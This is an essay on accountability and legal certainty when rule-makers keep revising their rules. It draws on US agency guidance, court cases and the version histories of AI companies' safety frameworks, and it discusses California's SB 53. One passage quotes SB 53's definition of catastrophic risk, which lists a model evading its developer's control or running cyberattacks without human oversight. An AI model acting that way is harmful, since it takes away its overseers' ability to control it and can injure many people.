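# Accountability of rule-makers that keep revising their rules

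## What accountability and legal certainty ask of a changing rule

Regulators and companies that govern fast-moving fields, such as artificial intelligence (AI), often rewrite their rules, usually for good reason. But in doing so they can also change the standard by which others would judge them. Two ideas about public power, accountability and legal certainty, are relevant to this problem. Accountability is a relationship in which a rule-maker must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Legal certainty is the principle that people should be able to know the rules that apply to them and plan by them.

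Recent changes to the rules on US agency guidance have strained both accountability and legal certainty. Federal agencies issue many guidance documents explaining how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. In 2019 President Donald Trump ordered every agency to put its guidance in a public database and set up a procedure for the public to petition to withdraw or change a document. Several departments wrote rules to carry out the order. On January 20, 2021, President Joe Biden revoked the order and told agencies to rescind those rules. The Department of Labor soon rescinded its own, which it thought deprived it of "necessary flexibility". Kate Bowers describes these changes in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), along with an earlier change, in which President Barack Obama revoked President George W. Bush's 2007 order on guidance but kept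 the accompanying bulletin.

Both changes were legal. Trump's order responded to a complaint that agencies used guidance to coerce people without proper procedure, and Biden's responded to a worry that the new procedures would slow agencies down when the country needed them to act. Still, a firm that objected to a piece of Labor Department guidance had a formal way to say so in 2020 and had lost it by the following spring, even if the guidance had not changed.

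### Accountability needs a text to refer to

By 2007, people used "accountability" to mean almost anything admirable in government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* and proposed a narrower definition that an observer could test cases against. An actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition is general. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be a court, a minister, an audit office or a journalist.

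Accountability depends on a text that stays the same long enough for both sides to refer to it. An actor explains its conduct by comparing what it did with what it undertook to do. AI developers, for instance, rate how dangerous their own models are. OpenAI found that its o1-preview model reached the "medium risk threshold" because it could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. OpenAI makes these ratings under its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, version 2 of the framework has High and Critical thresholds but no Medium. Anyone who wants to know what OpenAI was asserting about o1-preview has to find the earlier version.

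Questioning is also harder when rules keep changing, because the person asking needs to know which rule to ask about. Detainees at the American prison at Guantanamo Bay demanded hearings before a proper tribunal, with a chance to answer the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) uses their example to show that procedure depends on the state of the rules, because it is hard to argue a case when the law governing it is secret, vague or constantly changing.

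A forum needs a standard as well as facts to judge an actor's conduct. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Introduction* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose definition of accountability includes "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct." If the actor can change the standard while the forum deliberates, the forum either judges past conduct by the new rule or has no standard to judge it by.

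For Bovens, consequences need only be possible. They range from fines to a minister's resignation or a ruined public reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement but typically has to leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. This works only if the ombudsman, parliament and the minister all use the same version of the rule.

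Bovens also stressed that actors account to a forum after the fact. When a rule changes often, the version at issue has usually been replaced by then, and the people who wrote it may have left. Bovens observed that committee members often leave before their ideas take effect, or before anyone can see that they did not work, so that an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". When the people who wrote a rule have left, a forum has to rely mostly on the dated text and whatever reasons they recorded.

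His definition excludes openness and consultation, which people often take for accountability. Openness gives a forum information, but publishing a document does not by itself oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consultation is a form of participation, in which the public gives its views before a rule is made. Accountability begins when somebody has to justify the decision. A rule-maker could therefore publish every draft and invite comments on all of them without being accountable to anyone.

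### How much stability legal certainty needs

The classic argument for stable rules comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who made it through a fable in *The Morality of Law* (1964). A king named Rex tries to make laws for his subjects and fails in eight ways, which include deciding each case as it comes, keeping his rules secret and making them retroactive. The seventh, as listed in the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), is changing the rules so often that the subject "cannot orient his action by them". The eighth is a mismatch between the rules the ruler announces and the rules officials apply. These two failures tend to occur together, because an official who has missed the latest amendment will apply the old rule.

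Fuller went further and argued that a total failure on any of the eight counts leaves no legal system at all. He thought nobody could have a moral obligation to obey a rule that "changed every minute". *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), course notes from a philosophy of law class at Pomona College, objects that a state can have laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey, and that a gang leader directing his henchmen would need to follow Fuller's advice too. This is a good objection to Fuller's claim about morality, but the gang leader example rather supports his point about stability, because people cannot follow instructions that keep changing, whatever the instructions are for.

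Legal certainty matters largely because it lets people plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted government bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people could foresee how it would use its power and arrange their affairs accordingly. The English judge Tom Bingham argued that no one would choose to do business involving large sums in a country where the parties' rights and obligations were undecided.

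Rules hardly ever change every minute, though. The real cases are rules that change every year or every few months, and for those Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, is a more useful guide. In a 1977 essay, he included stability in his own list of what the rule of law requires, and he treated it as a matter of degree. He argued that laws should be relatively stable because people use them for long-term plans as well as daily decisions. An importer with a shipment on the dock needs to know only today's tariff, but to decide whether to build a warehouse, the same importer needs a fair idea of the tariff five years from now. A rule that works well for the first decision may be useless for the second.

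Raz did not say how many revisions a year would be too many, and it is hard to see how he could have. How much change is tolerable depends on what lawyers call reliance, meaning what people have done or spent on the assumption that the rule would stay the same. Raz left room for measures that change quickly, writing that particular laws should be made under "open and relatively stable general rules". On this view, a government may alter a tariff every week, provided that the rules about who may alter it, how, and with how much notice stay stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz also held that the rule of law is only one of the virtues a legal system can have. A government may sometimes have to give up some of it for the sake of something else.

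European lawyers have reached a similar position. In *Beyond Predictability*, Elina Paunio writes that legal certainty requires a balance between stability and flexibility. Paunio separates formal certainty, the predictability of legal decisions, from substantive certainty, the acceptability of those decisions. A rule can be predictable but unacceptable if everyone knows exactly what it requires and can see that the requirement has become absurd.

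### The case for changing rules

Much of the pressure to revise rules comes from technology developing faster than legislatures and agencies can make rules about it, which writers on technology law call the pacing problem. A statute may take years, and by the time it applies, the products that prompted it may have left the market. Company safety frameworks show how short a rule's useful life can be. The first one appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, when METR counted twelve companies with such policies, Google DeepMind's was at version 3.0, Anthropic's at 2.2 and OpenAI's at 2. All twelve policies included provisions for updating them.

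Early rules also rest on thin evidence. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework by saying that understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving". G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges in its framework that there is less research on AI tools that design biological molecules than on other threats, and commits to developing measures for them over time. A company that wrote a precise number into its policy at that stage and treated it as permanent would have been holding to a guess.

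Keeping a rule that has gone wrong also does harm, and can undermine the legal certainty that stability is meant to protect. The European Commission's Regulation No 482/74 classified certain goods under one subheading of the old Common Customs Tariff. The Combined Nomenclature later replaced that tariff and had significantly different subheadings, but the Commission did not amend the regulation. In Case C-143/93, the European Court of Justice held that legal certainty had required the Commission to amend it, so that traders could know their rights and obligations without ambiguity. Because traders could no longer work out what the regulation covered, customs authorities could not apply it to goods imported after January 1, 1988.

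Fuller himself doubted that general rules suit every task of governing. He thought some work calls for what he termed managerial direction, where someone in charge adjusts instructions as circumstances change. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2018), in *The Morality of Administrative Law*, argued that American administrative law has developed its own morality, close to Fuller's. As Ted Hirt (2020) summarises in *Is Our Modern Administrative State Unmoored from the Morality of Law?*, they cautioned that a court holding agencies to Fuller's principles must also weigh the agencies' capacities, budgets and objectives, and that an agency will sometimes have to proceed case by case or use an open-ended standard.

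Richard Epstein, a law professor with a strong attachment to private property, rejected their conclusion in a 2020 book. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2025), he objects that defenders of modern administrative law never consider the regulated party's perspective. He writes that letting agencies reverse their own rules protects administrators' discretion "only at the cost of increasing the risk" to private parties.

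Epstein is right that firms bear the risk of a rule change. A firm that built a plant to meet last year's standard has to pay to meet this year's, while the official who changed the standard does not. But firms also bear risk when bad rules stay in place, as the customs traders did, so his point works better as an argument about the conditions for change than as one against it. Procedural requirements have drawbacks too. Some of the people Bowers cites warn that if Congress or the president adds many requirements for issuing guidance, agencies will issue less of it and decide matters case by case, leaving outsiders less sure what to expect.

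### Four kinds of text

Whether anyone can hold a rule-maker to a changing rule depends a good deal on the kind of text it is. Four kinds are common in this field, and they differ in who writes them, who can change them and what force they have.

In the United States, a legislative rule is a regulation with the force of law that a federal agency makes under authority delegated by Congress. The agency normally has to go through notice and comment first. It publishes the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, takes comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final rule, generally at least thirty days before it takes effect. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court, which can set it aside if it finds it arbitrary or unlawful. In Bovens's terms, the comment period alone is participation, but the duty to answer comments,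 enforced by the courts, brings the procedure close to accountability.

A guidance document has no legal force of its own. It may be an interpretive rule, which states how the agency reads a statute or regulation, or a policy statement, which says how the agency plans to use its discretion, for example in choosing whom to prosecute. An agency can issue one without notice and comment and revoke it just as quickly. Agencies value that speed, but it also draws complaints. The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo found in interviews that firms often feel pressure to follow guidance even where no official intends to force them.

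Soft law is the wider category of guidelines, codes and recommendations that influence what people do without legally binding them. International organisations, regulators and expert bodies all write it. One example that covers legal certainty is the Rule of Law Checklist, published by the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe. *The Venice Commission and the Lawmaking Process in Constitutional Reconstruction* (2025) describes the Checklist as the most notable of the Commission's soft-law instruments. The Commission adopted an updated version in December 2025, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers endorsed it in May 2026, according to the Council's *The Rule of Law Checklist*. Under legal certainty, the new text covers the stability of legal frameworks, according to Ombudsman Malta's *Rule of law*. The University of Exeter blog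 Dignity & Democracy highlights its emphasis on consolidated public access to laws, which means that people can read the current law in one place with all amendments included. Governments are not legally bound by the Checklist, but people will probably cite it to criticise those that ignore it.

A safety framework is a set of rules a company writes for itself. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks it compared set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protective measures. Eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development of a model. Some frameworks use firmer language than others. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI's document lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

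These frameworks began as voluntary promises but are starting to gain legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. This is unusual compared with ordinary regulation because the state can enforce the text, but the company writes it and may later change it.

| Text | Who writes it | Who can change it | Legal force |
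|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule | A government agency, under power from the legislature | The agency, normally through notice and comment again; the legislature by statute | Binds the public and the agency |
| Guidance document | A government agency | The agency, quickly and usually without public comment; the legislature can override it | None of its own, though courts sometimes find that a document binds in practice |
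| Soft law | International organisations, regulators, expert bodies | The body that issued it, by its own procedure | None of its own; works through influence |
| Company safety framework | The AI company | The company | None of its own, unless a statute such as Senate Bill 53 requires the company to comply |

The last row also reverses the usual question of reliance. When an agency suddenly changes a regulation, the change mostly hurts the firms that have to obey it, and these are the parties Epstein had in mind. When a company loosens its safety framework, it gains freedom, and those who may have relied on the old text are customers, employees, governments and members of the public, most of whom have no contract with the company. Rule-of-law theory developed around the state and has not settled how to deal with this. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that the updated Checklist came amid growing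 concern about whether such principles should apply to private bodies with state-like power that no state has delegated to them.

For any of the four kinds of text, Bovens's definition and the demands of legal certainty come down to a set of practical questions:

1. Can an outsider find the text in force, and the text that was in force on an earlier date?
2. Does the text bind the body that wrote it, or may that body depart from it at will?
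3. When the rule-maker changes the text, does it have to explain why?
4. What protects people who prepared for the old rule when a change comes late?
5. Can those affected object, and does anyone have to answer them?
6. Can they take the matter to court, even when the text has no formal legal force?
7. Can an auditor establish whether someone complied, when the rule changed during the period under audit?
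8. Did the rule-maker settle in advance who could revise the rule, on what grounds and by what steps?

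## Publishing every version and showing what changed

An outsider can work out which rule applied on a given day if the rule-maker keeps five things. Each version needs its own number or date, so that two people can tell whether they are reading the same text. It also needs an effective date, because a rule may be published weeks before it applies. Old versions have to stay public in an archive. A redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version, saves readers from comparing the two texts line by line. A change log describes the changes in ordinary sentences.

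Software makes a redline by comparing two files, so it shows every edit, including those nobody thought worth mentioning. A person writes the change log and chooses what goes into it, so it can leave edits out. Readers in a hurry will prefer the log, unless they do not quite trust the rule-maker and want to check the redline.

### What US law requires

The United States began keeping a proper record of its regulations after officials enforced a deleted rule for about a year. In 1933 the federal government was limiting oil production under an industry code, and an executive order amending the code accidentally deleted the paragraph that enforced the production quotas. Government lawyers discovered the deletion only when *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* was on its way to the Supreme Court. Congress passed the Federal Register Act in 1935.

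Agencies now publish each regulation, and each amendment to it, in the *Federal Register*. The Code of Federal Regulations gathers the rules in force into one text, and its online edition shows a rule as it stood on any date back to 2017. Amendments are written as instructions, such as to revise one paragraph and remove another. Because an agency changes a regulation by publishing these instructions, it is very hard for it to leave a change out of the record. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally cannot hold people to a rule that it should have published but did not, unless they actually knew about it.

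The record for guidance is patchier. The same Act requires agencies to publish interpretations and policy statements of general application in the *Federal Register*, and to post others in online "reading rooms" with an index. It does not require them to mark what changed between versions or note which memo replaced which. Someone who needs a superseded memo may have to file a request and wait. The penalty for not publishing is also weaker, since an agency that has failed to publish its guidance can often enforce the underlying statute or regulation without citing the guidance.

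Under a 2007 bulletin that Obama kept, agencies were to date their significant guidance and name any document it replaced. Trump's 2019 order went further by barring agencies from keeping a guidance document in effect unless it was in their public database. Outsiders could then easily check whether a document was in force, but a clerical error could cancel good guidance. The requirement ended when Biden revoked the order.

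### The versions of Anthropic's policy

No general statute requires AI companies to keep an archive like the one for federal regulations, although California now requires large developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an unusually full record anyway. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an effective date on the cover and a change log at the back. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, is the ninth version since September 2023. The company took almost thirteen months to replace the first version, but it issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, the last four about a month apart on average.

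Anthropic (2026) links to the old versions of its policy on a separate web page and gives the date each took effect. At the end of April 2026, the page had redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not for 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which include the policy's two largest revisions. Leaving out a redline is understandable for a complete rewrite, because it would be mostly crossed-out text followed by new text. Readers of a rewrite need something else, such as a table showing whether the company kept, altered or dropped each old commitment. The change log for version 3.0 has two sentences, which call the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and link to an announcement.

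The company also does more to maintain the record than it promises. In the policy, Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before its effective date, record the differences in the change log and keep the current version on its website. It does not promise there to keep old versions online, though it does make that promise for its Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals. Because Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, outsiders may get no warning.

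### Which text applied in April and July 2026

Two questions about Anthropic's rules show how such a record works, since the answer to each depends on the date. The first is whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors, had to approve the choice of external reviewers. These reviewers comment on the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to describe the dangers its models pose. The second is which employees had to receive those reports without redactions.

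| Date | Version in force | Choice of external reviewers | Who had to receive the unredacted Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the Trust | Regular-clearance staff |
| April 30, 2026 | 3.2 | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Regular-clearance staff |
| July 7, 2026 | 3.3 | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Regular-clearance staff |
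| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | At least 200 employees; all regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted copy |

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the company select reviewers "in consultation with the Board and LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, gave the Trust the power to approve the selection, according to its log entry. On April 28, the company could therefore still have appointed a reviewer whom the Trust opposed. It is unclear from the log entry whether the Trust's approval was needed for a reviewer chosen before April 29 who started work afterwards.

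The staff rule in force on July 7 has to be inferred from the log. The log lists no change to that rule in versions 3.2 and 3.3, and its entry for 3.4 gives the previous rule as sharing with all regular-clearance staff. This is convincing if the log is complete, but someone who had to prove it, for example in a dispute over whether the company had withheld a report from an employee, would also want the text of 3.3.

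The July change also altered the meaning of a sentence that Anthropic did not edit. In both 3.1 and 3.4, the section on external review states that unredacted reports will go to "a large number of employees", who could object if the public version hid too much. That meant everyone with regular clearance in April, but by July 8 it could mean 200 people in a growing company. A redline would mark the new rule on sharing but not the sentence that depends on it. Anthropic said it narrowed the group because some information in the reports had become too sensitive to share so widely.

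Dates also affect which models a Risk Report must cover. Until July 7, a report had to cover every model that was public on the day of publication. Since July 8, the company can set a coverage date up to 30 days earlier, so a report can leave out a model released two weeks before publication. The company must still analyse that model separately if it is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section listing the changes to the policy since the previous report. This is sensible, because readers don't have to piece together several log entries to find out which rules a report followed.

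### Earlier wordings of the Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals rather than hard commitments, but its record of changes is more detailed than the policy's. Anthropic (2026) had logged twelve dated updates to it by October 19, 2026. A companion page, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), gives the full wording, target date and outcome of each goal the company has finished, altered or abandoned.

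One of those goals was to try out extreme security measures, such as isolated networks, through what the company calls "moonshot" projects. In April 2026 it set a May 15 deadline for the first phase of one project, an inventory of the components needed and a rough cost analysis. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30, explaining that it wanted the people involved to work on a broader security goal first. The main text of the Roadmap then mistakenly gave the date as September 15, and on July 29 the company corrected it and logged the correction. Without that log entry, anyone who had saved the page in June could reasonably have accused the company of quietly giving itself two more weeks.

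Keeping the old wording also lets outsiders check the company's assessment of its own work. In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. The archived goal described simulating isolated networks with matching physical security controls, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same October entry that it had not focused on the physical controls. Readers can decide whether "broadly" is fair by checking the archived goal, which the current Roadmap no longer includes.

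Another entry shows why readers need both versions of a text as well as the company's description of the change. Anthropic publishes the principles it wants its models to follow in a document called Claude's Constitution. In the Roadmap, the company originally promised to bring the public version into line within 90 days of relevant internal updates. On July 10 it announced that it had "clarified the language", so that the 90 days would run from the internal or external deployment of a model trained on the new Constitution. The company may well have meant this all along. But a company can revise a document months before it deploys a model trained on the revision, so the new wording, read literally, could make the public wait longer.

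In October Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution because the check had found nothing that its other reviews missed. However, version 3.4 of the policy summarises plans from the Roadmap and other documents, and it includes systematic alignment assessments, which were part of the retired goal. Anthropic reports that it still carries these out, but the documents give different impressions of whether it has promised to. When rules are spread over several documents, a change to one should prompt a check of the others, because a separate log for each document will not reveal mismatches between them.

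### Changes the logs left out

Anthropic says it will log every change to the policy both on its web page and in the policy document, but the two logs do not always match. For version 3.1, the document's log lists three changes, while the web page describes only two. The missing change concerns how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. The omission is minor, but a redline would have shown the change.

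A bigger omission became public in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had once promised to define ASL-4 before releasing a model at ASL-3. It had not done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and the old versions on the company's website. Obsolete noted that the main version history did not explicitly flag the promise's removal.

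Obsolete was right about the web page, where the entry for version 2.1 mentions a new commitment to reconsider capability thresholds but not the old commitment it replaced. The log inside the policy document does record the decision, and justifies it on the grounds that defining each next level in advance would add needless complexity. But the log lists the decision under March 2025, while the spokesperson had pointed to October 2024. To find out when the promise lapsed, an outsider has to compare the old versions, which Anthropic has kept online.

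OpenAI similarly left a change off its list when it replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as having a sharper focus, stronger requirements and clearer guidance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found that the new version had also dropped a requirement from the first framework, of December 2023, to run safety tests on fine-tuned models. These are models that have had further training for a particular purpose, which can bring out abilities the original did not show. On his reading, OpenAI would now run such tests only if it planned to release a model's weights, the trained parameters that let other people run and modify it.

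Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He was "overall happy" to see the update and accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, so his main complaint was that OpenAI had dropped them without saying so. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi similarly warned readers about the new framework's list of changes: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog."

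To check Adler's claim, a reader needs the 2023 text, in which OpenAI (2023) had already called the framework a "living document". AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, has a copy, but labels it unofficial and warns that it may lack footnotes and tables. The copy is good enough for finding a missing paragraph, though a court or an auditor would want the original.

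The companies also date their versions differently. Anthropic prints the day a version takes effect, while the cover of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the day it was last updated. The two dates usually coincide, but if a new safeguard applies only from the following month, a "last updated" date will mislead anyone who takes it for the start of the rule. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* gives revisions more attention, with a chapter on managing changes that includes how the company updates and approves the text.

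Companies also explain their revisions in blog posts, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025 for version 3.0 of its framework. These posts are often the best introduction for a newcomer, but they are poor evidence of what a company removed, since their writers tend to focus on what is new. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the research organisation GovAI supplied much of what a fuller log would have included. Its long analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, went back to the original policy's commitment to pause development if safeguards were not ready, which Anthropic had dropped in its unconditional form. Anthropic did explain that change in the introduction to the new policy, although the log entry does not mention it.

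A complete redline would take these companies very little work, because a word processor can compare the old and new files in seconds. Secrecy is a real concern with some safety documents, and Anthropic redacts parts of its Roadmap to avoid helping attackers. But a redline of two public texts discloses no secrets. It does give critics a list of every weakened sentence, which may be the more practical reason some versions lack one.

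### Outside trackers

Where companies do not keep a full record, others have started keeping one. *Preparedness Framework (Updated April 15, 2025)* is an entry in ConductAtlas, a commercial service that saves companies' policies, alerts subscribers on the day a text changes and rates the severity of each document's terms. The service covers 352 platforms, and at one point it had counted 27 changes by OpenAI alone in 30 days. Most edits to a company's terms have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so subscribers still have to work out which of the 27 matter.

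The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does more of that sorting. Its Watchtower focuses on changes to AI companies' safety policies. In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had, without announcing it, removed from its website voluntary AI safety commitments it had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would make that clearer on the site.

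An outside tracker could show that the words had disappeared and roughly when, but not whether Anthropic still considered itself bound by them. The company answered that question only after someone noticed and complained.

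## Holding a rule-maker to the text in force

Courts in the United States, Britain and the European Union have all decided that a public authority may change its rule but must follow the existing one until it does. Authorities therefore have less room than companies to leave an old promise in doubt until somebody complains. Since January 2026, California has put large AI companies under a similar duty. The older cases help in judging how effective that duty is, because they cover many of the ways a rule-maker can get around its own text.

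### What the courts decided

In the United States, the principle comes from a deportation case. Joseph Accardi, who had entered the country from Canada without a visa, asked the government to let him stay. Congress had left such requests to the Attorney General's discretion, which the Attorney General had delegated by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had drawn up a confidential list of people he wanted to deport, including Accardi, and circulated it to the Board before it ruled. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that Accardi had a right to a hearing on the allegation. The Attorney General could amend the regulation to take back the decision, but until he did, he could not tell the Board what to decide.

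At the hearing, the judge accepted that the Board's members had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Supreme Court ruled against Accardi.

The principle had a harder test during Watergate. A Justice Department regulation protected the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, from dismissal except for "extraordinary improprieties". On October 20, 1973, the acting Attorney General, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox anyway. Three days later Bork revoked the regulation and backdated the revocation to October 21, so the regulation was still in force when he dismissed Cox. Within three weeks the department had issued a nearly identical regulation for Cox's successor. In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), Judge Gerhard Gesell held that the dismissal was illegal and called the revocation a "ruse". A department can revoke its regulations, but Gesell would not accept a revocation that lasted only long enough to get rid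 of Cox.

American courts do not hold agencies to everything they write. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let an agency relax procedural rules adopted to keep its own business in order, unless doing so seriously harmed the person complaining. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for benefits and did not advise her to apply in writing, as the agency's claims manual instructed. She lost benefits as a result. The Court held that the manual, an internal handbook without legal force, did not bind the agency.

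British courts go further, because they hold the government to its policies as well as its regulations. The Home Office detained Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty after they had served prison sentences, while it tried to deport them. Its published policy favoured release, but from April 2006 to September 2008 officials applied an unpublished policy of detaining nearly every foreign prisoner who had finished a sentence. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Supreme Court held by six to three that the detentions were unlawful. Lord Dyson, in the leading judgment, held that officials must follow the published policy rather than a conflicting unpublished one, unless they have good reason to depart from it.

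A perfect public archive would not have helped Lumba's lawyers before the secret policy became public, since it would have shown them a rule that officials had stopped using. The Court awarded each man only £1, because the Home Office would have detained both of them under the published policy too.

In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that the European Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing guidelines on fines and announcing that it would apply them. The guidelines were not rules of law, but the Commission could not depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons consistent with equal treatment. The case concerned fines that the Commission imposed in 1998 on companies for running a cartel in insulated pipes for district heating. It calculated the fines under the guidelines, which it had published that January, after the cartel had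 ended.

The pipe companies still lost. They argued that the Commission should have calculated the fines the way it did when they ran the cartel, but the Court answered that they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise its fines. The decision therefore gives outsiders a way to hold an authority to its current guidelines, but little protection against new ones.

American law on guidance takes almost the opposite approach, because courts there worry about agencies that follow their guidance too strictly. Under the binding-norm test, a guidance document must leave the agency free to use its discretion. If it does not, a court may treat it as a legislative rule issued without notice and comment, and strike it down. An American agency that promised to follow its guidance in every case would therefore risk a lawsuit.

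*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a 2022 student note in the Yale Law Journal, describes the trouble the test causes inside agencies. It draws on staff manuals, court filings and interviews with insiders at the federal agencies for job discrimination, workplace safety and immigration benefits. Officials at all three believed that guidance had to bind frontline staff for the agency to treat people consistently. Yet some courts have held that even frontline officials must remain free to depart from guidance from the agency head. On a milder view, it is enough that a supervisor or the agency head can make exceptions.

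The author proposes that judges consider separately how a document binds the agency's staff and how it binds the public. Among other things, a judge would ask whether the agency could have acted without the guidance, who the guidance is for, and whether the agency gives people a way to contest it. Considering the two separately also seems right from an outsider's point of view, because most people deal with a frontline official. They get much of the benefit of a stable rule if that official must follow it and only someone more senior can depart from it.

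A company's safety framework somewhat resembles such internal guidance, since staff are supposed to follow it and the leadership can change it. Until recently, however, no equivalent of *Accardi* applied to it. A customer might have sued over a misleading statement, but departing from the framework was not in itself illegal.

### What SB 53 requires

California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must take the following steps:

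1. Write a framework that describes how the company approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and how it will revisit and update the framework itself.
2. Publish the framework clearly and conspicuously on the company's website.
3. Implement the framework and comply with it.
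4. Review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate.
5. After a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The company must also publish a report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did to fulfil the framework. Outsiders can then compare each report with the framework. For models the company uses internally, it sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these stay confidential.

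SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a specified list, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

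A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that releases a model without a promised safeguard commits one violation or a new one each day.

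Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, though a watchdog or competitor that spots a breach can complain to the attorney general and to the press. The company's own staff may be the attorney general's best informants. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents when they report a violation. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel and a monthly update on what the company has done about their report.

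SB 53's rule against misleading statements has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. There is no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework can therefore still be in breach, although its honesty would probably reduce the penalty.

### Weakening the text and then complying with it

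Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model with strong hacking abilities until an outside firm has tested the safeguards. The company wants to release one on June 1 without the test. If it does so with the requirement still in place, it breaks SB 53. But if it deletes the requirement on May 31, releases the model the next day, and publishes the new framework with a justification by June 30, it appears to have complied. Nobody has to approve the deletion, and the law sets no standard for the justification beyond the ban on misleading statements.

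Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under California's AI safety law it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are." He added that the only requirement is that a company follow its rules once it has set them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The 30-day allowance is itself a problem, because the company's real rule can differ from its published rule during that time, as in *Lumba* but for a much shorter period. An attorney general could argue that the old text binds the company until the new one is public. The company could answer that the allowance would make little sense unless a change could take effect before publication. The statute does not settle this, but requiring the company to publish a change before relying on it would remove the question.

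*Accardi* has the same gap in principle, because an agency can also escape its rule by changing it. But an agency that wants to change a legislative rule normally has to go through notice and comment, which may take months or years, and someone can then challenge the result in court, while a company can change its framework in an afternoon. SB 53 also has nothing like Judge Gesell's ruling to stop a company from dropping a safeguard for one release and restoring it three weeks later, as long as the company publishes and justifies both changes.

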